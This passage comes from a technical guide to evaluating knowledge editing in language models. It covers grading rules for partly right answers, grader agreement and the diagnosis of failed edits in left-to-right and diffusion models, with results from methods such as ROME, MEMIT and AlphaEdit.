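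Park and Jo make part of this comparison during scoring by checking each output for both the new object and the old one. They let the model generate enough tokens to fit the longer of the two.

### Hard cases

**Aliases and spelling.** An answer is right if it unmistakably names the same thing. "Roentgen" is right for "Röntgen". "Horatio Coppola" for "Horacio Coppola" is probably a harmless misspelling, but graders should note it because it may come from a wrong token. The list of accepted aliases should specify whether a surname alone is enough. "Coppola" is a reasonable answer to a question about Stern's husband, but some readers would think of the film director. If the list doesn't accept surnames, "Coppola" is a partial-token error.

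An answer may share words with the target only because the old answer did. If the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model repeats the old answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", the shared words are left over from before the edit, and the answer is a full factual failure. If the old answer was instead "Harvard University" and the edited model writes "California Institute of Technology", the shared words are new, so the answer is a false partial-token error under step 2. It is weaker evidence of a half-working edit than "Horacio Quiroga", because the model may just have picked another well-known university.

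**Right tokens in the wrong order.** Order doesn't matter in a list. The SimpleQA grading template, which *SealQA* (2025) reprints, accepts "sasha and malia obama" when the reference names Malia first. "Coppola, Horacio", the form a library catalogue would use, is also right. But if the target is "Scott Thomas" and the model writes "Thomas Scott", it has named a different person, so this is a full factual failure. The grader should note that both tokens were present, since that may help in finding the cause.

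A one-token target can't be partly right. Answering "Nigeria" when the target is "Niger" is a full factual failure, however many letters the two words share. But the number of tokens in a target depends on the model. Park and Jo count 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact targets as one token for LLaMA-3, but only 20,442 for the masked diffusion model LLaDA. At least 92 targets can therefore come out partly right in LLaDA but not in LLaMA-3. Comparisons of partial-token errors between models should use only targets with the same number of tokens in both.

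One wrong digit in a number or date makes the fact false. Matching digits are weak evidence that an answer is partly right, since nearly all years of the last century start with "19". The safest rule is to treat each number as a single unit. Under this rule, answering "1936" when the correct answer is "1935" is a full factual failure, while answering "1 April 1936" instead of "1 April 1935" is a partial-token error that makes a false claim.

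A grading rule that allows rounding can count an edit as a success when the model still gives the old answer. The SimpleQA rules quoted in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. For a reference of 120k, they accept 115k and 124k and reject 113k. If an edit is meant to change 118k to 120k, they also accept the old answer.

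*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rounding rule with an explicit range for each question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, it accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. A range for an edited number must exclude the old answer. Version numbers and other identifiers should match exactly. Dates need only the precision the question asks for, so "1935" is right if the question asks for a year but incomplete if it asks for the day.

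**Refusals and hedges.** "I don't know" contains none of the target's content, so it is a full factual failure, though it makes no false claim. The same goes for "an Argentine photographer", which is true of Coppola but doesn't identify him. If the model named someone before the edit and refuses afterward, the edit had an effect, but not the intended one. A refusal is correct when the edit is meant to erase a fact, as in one task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where "I don't know" is the target.

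Hedging alone doesn't change the label, so "possibly Horacio Coppola" is right and "possibly Walter Gropius" is wrong. "Either Horacio Coppola or Walter Gropius" is a contradicted answer because it doesn't commit to the target. Graders should also separate refusals from nonsense. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, reports that the grading model chose "not attempted" too readily for irrelevant answers, false refusals and incoherent text.

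### An earlier set of error types

Zhang and colleagues sorted failed edits into four types: meaningless tokens, such as line breaks or repeated letters; missing tokens, where the model gives only part of the target; text unrelated to the fact; and partial replacement, where the model substitutes some of the target's key tokens and often keeps fragments of the old answer. Across the editing methods they compared on ZsRE, partial replacement was the most common error. They attributed this to a conflict between the model's existing knowledge and the target. For FT-L, the flawed form of fine-tuning, unrelated text was the most common error, at 47.3%. SERAC, which passes edited questions to a small separate model, tended to produce meaningless tokens. AdaLoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, sometimes missed tokens of the target.

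These error counts are mainly of historical interest. In the paper's revised main results, AdaLoRA scores 100.00% for success on ZsRE and SERAC scores 99.67%, which would leave almost no errors to sort. The counts must come from earlier runs or a different way of grading.

The four types also match the labels used here only in part:

| Type in Zhang and colleagues | Closest label here | Where the match fails |
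|---|---|---|
| Missing tokens | Partial-token error | The tokens that remain may all be shared with the old answer |
| Partial replacement | Partial-token error | The same |
| Unrelated text | Full factual failure | The text may follow a right answer |
| Meaningless tokens | Full factual failure | The model may be repeating a right answer |

The trouble is greatest for partial replacement, the largest group. "Illinois Institute of Technology" could count as partial replacement, but here it is a full factual failure if it was the old answer. The published total doesn't show how many answers were like this. A fluent, complete but wrong answer also has no obvious type. In an example from the same paper, the edit was supposed to change the Queen Amina Statue's material from bronze to limestone, but the model edited with AdaLoRA still wrote "bronze". That answer is meaningful and on topic, and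 it contains no fragment of the target. Since each type describes a single answer, none of them can show whether an edit was lost under paraphrase.

Another approach is to judge partial success by meaning. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) edited a model's internal representation of a person to reflect a sentence about that person's work. They called the edit partial when the model described Ronald, a history professor, as a professor of psychology, and incorrect when it described a dental graduate as an attorney.

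Judging by meaning suits long descriptions, which a model can word in many ways, but it leaves more to the grader, who has to decide, for example, how much of the meaning of "professor of history" "academic" captures. Token rules are easier to apply consistently to names and short phrases. Edits to whole documents need other categories. *DocMEdit* (2025) lists unexpected style changes among its errors, along with ignored updates, which correspond to keeping the old answer.

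### Checking that two graders agree

Two graders should label the same sample separately, without seeing each other's labels or knowing which editing method produced each answer. The usual figure to report is raw agreement, the share of answers that get the same label from both. *Theoria* (2026), for example, gives 184 out of 185 for two language models that graded answers to exam problems with the same prompt. Raw agreement can flatter the graders when most answers are right, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

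$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader had handed out the same number of each label at random. Suppose two graders label 200 answers as follows (the figures are constructed, and leave out contradicted answers for simplicity):

| | Grader B: right | Grader B: partial | Grader B: full failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: right | 138 | 2 | 0 |
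| Grader A: partial | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Grader A: full failure | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The two graders agree on 176 of 200 answers, or 88%. Chance alone would give about 54%, so kappa is about 0.74. These figures are good mainly because right answers are easy to recognise. The graders agree less on the partial label, which at least one of them used for 38 answers and both used for only 14 of those. A count of partial-token errors from either grader would be unreliable, so the report should also give agreement for each label. If failures are rare, the sample should include extra ones.

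Agreement between graders needs to be checked separately for pairs of answers, because changing the label on either answer can create or remove a paraphrase loss. If graders agree on 88% of single answers and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both labels in about 77% of pairs.

The graders should use their first labels to calculate agreement, then discuss the disagreements and rewrite the rules that caused them. In the example, most disagreements are over whether an answer is a partial-token error or a full factual failure, so the graders would review the rule on shared fragments first. They should test the new rules on fresh answers, since agreement on answers they have already discussed is weak evidence that the rules work.

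A model judge can help find the hard cases in advance. Haas and colleagues had one grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, and read the answers whose grades varied most. These included right answers with extra information, approximate numbers and soft refusals. This method can't find mistakes that the judge makes every time, so the human graders also need to check a random sample of the answers it graded consistently.

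## Diagnosing answers that are partly right

A model that answers "Horacio Quiroga" when the target is "Horacio Coppola" got the first word right and went wrong at the second. To diagnose the error, the tester needs to know why the wrong token had the highest score at that position. Let z_j(u) be the score that the unedited model would give token u at position j, given the text so far. Let e_j be the amount by which the edit raises the target's token t_j relative to the others. The edited model writes the target's token if

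$$z_j(t_j) + e_j > z_j(u) \quad \text{for every other token } u$$

This is a simplification, because an edit shifts each competing token by a different amount. But it shows why an answer that starts correctly can go wrong at a later token. The text so far may contain an error, a competing token may score very high, or the edit may have too little effect at that position.

### How one position affects the next

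The scores at each position depend on what the model has already written. Suppose that after the Stern edit the first token is "Walter" with probability 0.50 and "Horacio" with 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "Walter", and the model then almost certainly continues with "Gropius", the old answer, however much the edit raised "Coppola" after "Horacio". An early mistake in a left-to-right model thus tends to produce a full factual failure. Its partial-token errors should mostly have a right beginning and a wrong ending, though a wrong beginning can still be followed by a right ending that many names share, such as "Institute of Technology".

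If an edited model does not give an accepted answer within the first few tokens, a longer output rarely helps. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) tested edited versions of GPT-J and GPT2-XL at different output lengths, and accuracy on ZsRE stopped rising after a few tokens.

The old answer can also return after a correct first token. An edit changes a small part of the network, and whatever else contributed to "Walter Gropius" remains. The new answer has to outscore the old one at every position, so the model may write "Horacio Gropius". Zhang and colleagues attributed the partial replacements they counted to this kind of conflict. Common phrases can also compete with the new answer. Park and Jo use the example of changing Lionel Messi's team from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami. If a model edited in this way wrote "Inter Milan", the familiar name would be the likely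 cause, since the old answer contains neither word.

Edits also affect some tokens more than others. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, found that before an edit, Llama 2 had trouble predicting only certain tokens of the target, often the first. Given "Donald" or "Joe" in an answer about the US president, the model should be able to supply the surname from its original training. The usual editing objective keeps raising the probability of every token, so the easy ones become far too probable while the model is still learning the hard ones. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary training. Because teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens, the model can learn the easy later ones by copying, and the decisive early token gets too little of the training signal.

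If an editing method stops too soon or caps the size of the change, the edited model is most likely to miss the hard tokens. Missing a hard token usually causes a full factual failure if the token comes first, but it causes a partial-token error if the token comes later. "Coppola" is probably a hard token even after "Horacio", because other people called Horacio are better known.

### Answers that run to a paragraph

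ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit store the new value at the last token of the subject. Every token of the answer has to draw on that value through attention, and later tokens are farther from it. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AnyEdit* that the value's influence weakens with distance. If so, e_j in the inequality above would shrink as j grows.

The researchers cut sample texts to various lengths and edited them into Llama3-8B-Instruct. They also used causal tracing to measure how much changing the prompt's internal states shifted the probability of the target text. As the texts grew longer, this shift shrank and the edits became less successful. On the researchers' own dataset, whose targets run to 458 tokens, MEMIT and AlphaEdit performed much worse on targets longer than about 30 tokens.

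The fall in the probability shift is weaker evidence than it looks. If the measure is the probability of the whole text, it will shrink with length even without any fading, because it is a product of more and more factors. Jiang and colleagues also state the limit as a proposition, which they call an efficacy barrier. For N edits with prompts X_i and target texts Y_i, it gives the upper bound on success as

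$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(P(Y_i \mid X_i) - \max_{Y' \neq Y_i} P(Y' \mid X_i)\Bigr)$$

where P is the probability after the best change to a single token's internal state. Each term is +1 if the target is the most probable output and −1 if another output is more probable. This mostly restates what it means for an edit to succeed. Length doesn't appear in the formula, so the case for fading rests on the experiments.

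AnyEdit, a proposed repair, splits the target answer into chunks. With the correct earlier chunks as input, it changes the model's internal state at the end of each chunk so that the model produces the next one. It was tested on UnKEBench, a set of long free-text answers, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in word sequences. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 23.7 before editing, 30.5 after editing with MEMIT and 93.0 after editing with AnyEdit. Adding chunking to existing methods increased editing time by about a quarter.

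But UnKE, which they also class as single-token editing, scored 93.3 without chunks. It retrains a whole layer by gradient descent, while MEMIT computes a more restricted change. So distance alone can't explain MEMIT's poor result, and the limited capacity of its update may matter as much. ROUGE-L also doesn't show whether a failed text started well and drifted or was wrong from the start.

Fading is unlikely to cause errors in names of two to four tokens, because these are far shorter than the 30 tokens at which MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse.

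### Names of one to four tokens

Park and Jo measured the effect of target length in left-to-right models and masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model learns by predicting randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. To generate text, it fills in a row of masks over several steps. After each step it predicts the remaining positions again with the new token visible, so it may write "Coppola" before "Horacio".

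They compared two pairs of models of similar size: LLaMA-3 with the diffusion model LLaDA, and Qwen2.5 with Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights. They edited all four with MEMIT. For the diffusion models, they placed one mask after the prompt for each target token, so "Inter Miami" would need two masks. They then searched for a value that made the model predict all the target tokens while every one of them was masked.

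The facts came from KAMEL, with 200 for each target length. The models generated freely, up to the length of the target, and an edit succeeded if the complete target appeared in the output. These are the success rates on the original wordings, as percentages:

| Model | Type | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | Left-to-right | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
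| LLaDA | Diffusion | 92 | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | Left-to-right | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 97 | 88 | 47 | 34 |

Completion rates should fall somewhat as targets get longer, because each added token is another chance for error. If each token had the same chance of success as a single-token target, LLaMA would complete 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of the four-token targets. The measured rate of 89% is within sampling error of that, so LLaMA shows little sign of fading. The same calculation gives 72% for LLaDA, but the measured rate is 27%, a gap too large to be explained by small independent errors.

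The facts differ from one length to the next, and the single-token facts cover only 18 relations, compared with 34 or 35 for the longer ones. But both models in a pair had to learn the same facts, so this doesn't explain why the diffusion models did so much worse. Three further pairs showed the same pattern. As length increased from one token to four, success fell by 0.09 to 0.18 in the left-to-right models and by 0.47 to 0.73 in the diffusion models.

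Left-to-right models can still do badly on longer names. Park and Jo also made 100 separate edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark whose popular entities mostly have multi-token names. Only 44% of the edits to LLaMA-3 passed the benchmark's initial check, compared with 99% for Qwen2.5. The reason for the low LLaMA-3 figure is unclear.

They then sorted LLaDA's failed answers on KAMEL. A partial failure had at least one target token in its correct position, and a complete miss had none. Partial failures made up 74.1% of the failures on two-token targets, 63.0% on three-token targets and 59.9% on four-token targets. As percentages of all 200 facts at each length, the results are:

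| Tokens in target | Complete target | Partial failure | Complete miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5 | 30.0 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 29.5 |

At every target length, most failures are partial, but complete misses increase faster as targets get longer. This is a little surprising, because a longer target gives the model more chances to get at least one token right. On average, the failed answers contained roughly a third of the target's tokens somewhere in the output.

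The count of partial failures probably overstates how often an edit half worked. It includes tokens that the target shares with the old answer, and overlaps such as "University" are likely because both answers come from the same relation. The count also has no baseline from the unedited model. However, the rule misses a correct word that has moved by one position.

Diffusion models make similar errors without any factual edit. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that works out a sum correctly but then writes 4440 instead of 1440. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), in 79.9% of the errors that the diffusion model LLaDA2.1 made on a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the reasoning was correct but the final answer was corrupted. LLaDA2.1 can also revise tokens it has already written. In one case, it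 changed the first digit of the correct answer, 857, from 8 to 6 before it had enough context. A partial-token error in a diffusion model may therefore come from the way the model generates text.

### Revealing the correct tokens

LLaDA may have failed on longer targets because a wrong token caused errors in later predictions, or because the edit stopped working once any position was filled. To distinguish these explanations, Park and Jo ran a control on the facts for which LLaDA predicted every target token correctly from the fully masked row. They revealed the first correct token and checked the predictions for the positions still masked, then repeated the test with the first two correct tokens revealed.

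After one correct token was revealed, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong for 33.1% of the two-token targets, 35.1% of the three-token targets and 53.4% of the four-token targets. After two correct tokens were revealed, this happened for about 19% of both the three-token and four-token targets. Filling a masked position was enough to disrupt the edit. Errors spreading from a wrong token can't explain these losses, because every revealed token was correct.

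The likely reason is that every position in a diffusion model can influence every other, so filling in part of the answer changes the model's internal state at the subject, where the edited layer gets its key. The editor fitted the new value only to the key from the fully masked row. In a left-to-right model, the subject comes before the answer, so its key can't change as the answer grows. The editor for such a model also fits each target token given the correct earlier tokens, which is the same context the model has during generation if its answer is correct so far. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also describes the problem as specific to diffusion decoding.

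But this can't be the whole explanation. Park and Jo also had LLaDA fill all the positions in one step, which avoids half-finished answers. The edits succeeded on only 40% of three-token targets and 31% of four-token targets, compared with 33% and 27% when LLaDA filled one position at a time. Most failures on the longer targets therefore occurred even in the state for which the editor had optimised the value. One possible reason is that the model has to choose each token without seeing the others. Another is that MEMIT's weight change only approximates the values it is meant to store.

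### The repair

Park and Jo changed how the editor searches for the new value. The first step still uses the fully masked row. Each later step reveals a random number of correct tokens, from none to all but one, at random positions, and the editor optimises the predictions for the rest. The final weight calculation stays the same. This change raised LLaDA's success from 0.60 to 0.87 on two-token targets, from 0.33 to 0.76 on three-token targets and from 0.27 to 0.73 on four-token targets. On Dream, four-token success rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Paraphrase scores also improved.

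Part of the gain came from extra optimisation steps, since the repair used four times as many on LLaDA. With the extra steps but no revealed tokens, success on four-token targets reached 0.39. About 12 of the 46 percentage points gained therefore came from the extra steps, and 34 from revealing tokens. Success also depended on which tokens the editor revealed. On three-token targets, it was 0.76 when the editor revealed tokens at random positions and 0.585 when it revealed them from left to right.

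The repair also helped other editing methods. On LLaDA, it raised four-token success from 0.34 to 0.91 with AlphaEdit, but only from 0.57 to 0.67 with PMET, a method related to MEMIT that also optimises a change to the attention part and then discards it. On DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, it raised MEMIT's four-token success from 0.13 to 0.37, so most of these edits still failed.

These gains support the diagnosis less than they seem to. The repair also raised success from 0.31 to 0.72 when LLaDA filled all four positions at once, which involves no half-finished answers. Training on half-finished answers therefore seems to strengthen the edit in general, as well as preparing the model to complete them. Park and Jo accept that the mismatch is not the only cause of failure on longer targets.

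### Evidence from left-to-right models

The split between partial failures and complete misses comes from a single diffusion model, LLaDA. No one seems to have published a similar count for a left-to-right model, so the range of 59.9% to 74.1% may not apply to LLaMA or Qwen. *SUIT* (2025) and *HoReN* both score answers by the share of matching tokens, which gives half a name some credit but doesn't show how many answers were partly right.

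The strict scores from Jeong and colleagues are more useful for diagnosing partly right answers. Of the 2,313 ZsRE targets with more than one token, only about nine failed the strict rule on Llama-3. The gap between the strict score and the token-match score implies that these answers had roughly 60% of their tokens right on average. But the test used teacher forcing, and nine answers are too few to show a pattern.

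The two grades that Yang and colleagues gave to the same freely generated answers allow a rough lower limit. If M is the token-match score and R is the share of answers judged right, the average match among the wrong answers must be at least

$$\frac{M - R}{1 - R}$$

because the right answers can contribute at most R to the score. For ROME, with the instruction before the question, M was 0.851 and R was 0.783. The wrong answers therefore matched at least 31% of positions on average. No answer can match more than 100% of its positions, so at least 31% of the wrong answers had one or more tokens in place. The corresponding limits are 28% for MEMIT, 21% for WISE and 20% for FT-M.

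So partly matching answers are fairly common in left-to-right models too, though the true shares could be much higher than these limits. Some of the matches will be words such as "of" or remnants of the old answer. The judge may also have rejected a few answers that matched the target completely.

### Checks for a single answer

The first check is to compare the failed answer, token by token, with the target and with the unedited model's answer to the same prompt. "Horacio Gropius" suggests that the model returned to the old answer at the second position, while "Horacio Quiroga" suggests that a better-known name displaced the target. If the unedited model already produced the token that matches the target in that position, the match is not evidence that the edit had any effect.

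The next check is to add the correct first token to the prompt and let the model continue freely. The unedited model needs the same test because, as Liu, Dong and colleagues point out, a model may complete a name correctly without having learned anything from the edit.

| Edited model completes the target | Unedited model completes it | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit affected the later tokens, and the first token was the obstacle |
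| Yes | Yes | The first token was the obstacle, and the rest may come from original training |
| No | Yes | The edit damaged a continuation that the model already knew |
| No | No | The edit had too little effect on the later tokens |

If the model already gets the first token right, the tester should look at the probabilities at the position where the answer goes wrong. Suppose the edit raises the probability of "Coppola" after "Horacio" from 0.01 to 0.35, while "Quiroga" has 0.40. The edit had a large effect at the second position, but "Coppola" is still slightly less likely than "Quiroga". If the probability of "Coppola" stays at 0.01, the edit had no useful effect there.

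For a long answer, the tester can calculate the gain at every position:

$$g_j = \log P_{\text{edited}}(t_j \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}) - \log P_{\text{unedited}}(t_j \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Both models receive the prompt p and the correct earlier tokens, so a mistake on one token can't affect later ones. Tokens that the unedited model already predicted well have little room to improve, so they should be left out. If the gain declines steadily across the remaining tokens, that suggests fading. An isolated failure where the gain is still large suggests a strong competing token at that position.

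A diffusion model needs a different test. The tester first has the model fill all the answer positions in one step, then reveals correct tokens one at a time, including tokens from later in the answer. If the one-step answer is right but becomes wrong when a correct token is revealed, the edit fails when the answer is partly filled in.

A single answer can't show whether target length affects success, so the tester also has to group results by the number of tokens in the target. The overall rate can hide a lower rate on longer targets. In one set of 500 CounterFact edits, Park and Jo found that LLaDA produced the target for 454 (91%), but for only 11 of the 19 targets with more than one token. The tester can then compare each group's success rate with the single-token rate raised to the power of the target's length, as in the calculation for LLaMA and LLaDA above. Results from small groups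 are only suggestive, and even with 200 facts, a measured rate of 27% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

### Whether the edit took hold

A partial-token error is good evidence that an edit had some effect if the matching token is distinctive and the unedited model didn't produce it. For example, "Horacio" in an answer about Stern's husband would be good evidence if the unedited model answered "Walter Gropius". The tester should also ask about another photographer's husband. If the model answers "Horacio" again, the edit has probably made the name more likely in general, without tying it to Stern.

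Even a specific match shows only that the edit moved the output towards the target. The model may have learned to link Stern with the word "Horacio" without linking her to Coppola. An edit that ends in a full factual failure may still have had an effect. In the earlier example, the model wrote "Walter Gropius", but the probability of "Horacio" was only five percentage points lower. That edit may have come closer to success than one that produces "Horacio Quiroga".

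It is also unclear whether partly right edits are easier to repair than wrong ones. Park and Jo report success rates before and after their correction, but not which failed answers became right. The extra successes may have come from partly right answers, wrong answers or both.

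## Diagnosing answers that are wholly wrong

When an answer shares nothing distinctive with the target, the best clue to the cause is what the model wrote instead. The table uses the Stern edit again, with "Horacio Coppola" as the target and "Walter Gropius" as the old answer. The old answer and the failed answers are invented.

| Failed answer | What it is | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
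| "Walter Gropius" | The old answer | The edit was too weak or didn't reach this prompt | How far the edit moved the target's probability relative to the old answer's |
| "Diego Rivera" | A different answer of the right kind | The edit displaced the old answer, but the target never took hold or faded later | The answer right after the edit |
| "The museum opens at nine" | Unrelated text | Damage to the model, or trouble with the prompt format | The same format with an unedited fact |
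| "the the the the" | Meaningless repetition | Usually damage to the model | Unedited facts and a general test |

### The old answer

*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) gives a typical example of an old answer that persists: the model still dates the Declaration of Independence to 1776 after an update to 1777. The edit may have been too weak, or it may not have affected the prompt at all. A comparison of log probabilities can separate these. Let c be any opening words that the target and the old answer share, and let t and o be the first tokens at which they differ. The margin between them is

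$$m(q) = \log P(t \mid q, c) - \log P(o \mid q, c)$$

Comparing single tokens avoids distortions from differences in answer length. Suppose the margin for the Stern question was −6 before the edit, which makes "Walter" about 400 times as probable as "Horacio". If it is still −6 afterwards, the edit had no effect on this prompt. With GRACE or WISE, that usually means the lookup failed to match the question to a stored edit. If the margin has risen to −1, the edit closed most of the gap, and a stronger edit might succeed. If the margin is positive, greedy decoding from the same prompt can't produce the old answer, so the tester probably measured one prompt and generated from another, or used sampling.

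Another test for a weak edit is to apply it again. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, repeated AlphaEdit five times on LLaMA-3.1 (8B). Success on facts about little-known subjects rose from 82% to 87%, while success on famous subjects stayed at 88%. Repetition fixed only about a quarter of the failures on little-known subjects, so the rest must have had some other cause.

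### A different answer of the right kind

We can expect answers like "Diego Rivera" when an edit has made the old answer less likely but the target isn't the most likely answer. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, observed this while training edited models further. They chose 50 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL predicted with high confidence and used ROME to give each a false target. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, after removing passages that shared important words with the edited facts. During training, they sorted the probability of the first token into four groups: the target, the old answer, related terms (such as another company or another musical instrument) and everything else.

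Right after the edits, the targets had an average probability above 99%. Fine-tuning quickly lowered it and raised the probability of related terms, while the old answers stayed improbable. In one example, the prompt was "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" and the edit changed "Microsoft" to "Apple":

| Stage | Two most probable first tokens |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201 |
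| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004 |
| After 0.4 passes through the training text | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179 |
| After 0.8 passes | Intel 0.183, Apple 0.126 |
| After 2 passes | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147 |

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old answer. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they used one prompt per fact and the old answer might still appear under another wording. Still, the result suggests that if a model answers "Intel" where the target was "Apple", the edit may well have worked at first, so the tester should look at what happened to the model afterwards.

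How many edits later fine-tuning erases depends on the editing method. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned Llama3-8B to follow instructions, 37% of the edits made by ROME survived, compared with 63% of those made by plain fine-tuning and 82% of those made by MALMEN, a trained editor. In all three cases, between 82% and 83% of a separate set of unedited facts survived. Fifty edits is a small sample, but the gap between ROME and MALMEN is too large to be due to chance.

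Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a larger study with 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They tested each edit before and after fine-tuning, which gives four possible outcomes. A stable edit works both times, an erased edit works only before, an emergent edit works only after, and an impossible edit never works. Their main measure, the edit flip ratio, is the share of successful edits that fine-tuning erased:

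$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before and failed after}}{\text{edits that worked before}}$$

With 1,000 ZsRE edits in Llama2, AlphaEdit's success fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. Full fine-tuning reduced editing success by an average of 74% in Llama2 but by under 5% in GPT-J.

These losses looked much smaller on CounterFact. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered scores by 30 points on ZsRE and by about five on CounterFact. Cheng and colleagues suspect the difference comes from CounterFact's scoring, which compares the target only with the old answer. Wen and Zhang's result supports this, because an erased edit can still pass if related terms replace the target and the old answer stays improbable.

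The two studies seem to conflict on which layers are safe to train. Wen and Zhang found that edits survived as well as unedited facts did when they trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all layers, possibly because the unedited layers include those before the edit, which produce the key. If training changes those layers, the key may no longer retrieve the new value.

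### Several edits to one subject

Later edits can also displace the target answer of an earlier edit, especially if they concern the same subject. To study this, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark called S2RKE. It has 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 edits each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They compared edits that all shared a subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, using six methods on three models and repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did significantly worse when the edits shared a subject. The other methods showed little difference, but they were also less effective in general, so their scores had less room to fall.

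In a further test, only the first and last edits in a sequence shared a subject. The first edit scored much lower than in sequences where the last edit had a different subject, which shows that the last edit disturbed the first.

The cause is the key, which these methods take from the last token of the subject. An edit about Stern's husband and an edit about Stern's birthplace have nearly the same key. Suppose ROME makes the first edit with key k₁, leaving the weights W₁, and then makes the second with key k₂ and new value v₂*. From ROME's update formula, the second edit changes the layer's output for the first key by

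$$\Delta_2 k_1 = \frac{k_2^\top C^{-1} k_1}{k_2^\top C^{-1} k_2}\,\bigl(v_2^* - W_1 k_2\bigr)$$

If the keys are identical, the fraction equals one and the layer returns v₂* for both questions. The editor fitted that value to the question about Stern's birthplace, so the model may now name the wrong husband. Making both edits in one batch doesn't solve the problem, because MEMIT uses least squares, and the closest fit to two different values for one key is roughly their average.

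Duan and colleagues checked this explanation with pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J. When the two edits shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often. To diagnose a lost edit, the tester should therefore list every other edit to the same subject and repeat the original question after each one.

### Unrelated text and repetition

When an edited model produces unrelated text, the tester has to rule out the prompt format as the cause before concluding that the edit damaged the model. If the unedited model also produces unrelated text in that format, the edit isn't the cause. If only the edited model does, the next step is to test it on other facts that the unedited model answered correctly, to see how far the problem extends.

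The most sensitive check for unintended changes is to ask about other facts on the same subject. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing OpenAI's chief scientist and then asking who its CEO is. Five of the seven methods tested left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged in Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. This is much worse than the usual locality tests suggest.

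Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, suggest how one edit can affect other facts. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, where each fact states which entity lies a given number of steps from another. The model's internal states also formed rings. An edit that moved one entity had to distort the ring, which changed the model's answers about other entities.

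The damage grew with the distance between the old answer and the target. In the toy model, ROME lowered accuracy on facts it was supposed to preserve by about 2 points when the target was one step from the old answer, and by about 67 points when it was two steps away. Nishi and colleagues saw a similar but gentler pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct after 36 edits to the order of the months, where reasoning scores fell further as the targets moved further from the correct month. The toy model probably exaggerates the danger of a single edit, since all its knowledge lies on a few rings. Still, a target that is very unlike the old answer is a reason to check for damage more carefully.

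Checking other facts may not be enough. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five pairings of model and method, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Three pairings fell to about that level, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which dropped from 62.8% to 27.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal.

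A model that no longer works can therefore still have a positive margin. Damage doesn't always lower the MMLU score either. A gentle form of LoRA left it unchanged but roughly tripled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Anand estimated which keys to protect using 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. This may have contributed to the collapses by making AlphaEdit and MEMIT more harmful than normal.

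### After a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, one at a time, and then tested every edit under realistic conditions. The figures are percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, in that order:

| Method | Edited questions right | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 / 45.4 / 22.9 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 0.4 |
| ROME | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 2.8 / 0.0 |
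| MEMIT | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| WISE | 19.5 / 6.0 / 7.2 | 18.4 / 0.3 / 10.4 |
| GRACE | 1.5 / 1.8 / 2.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

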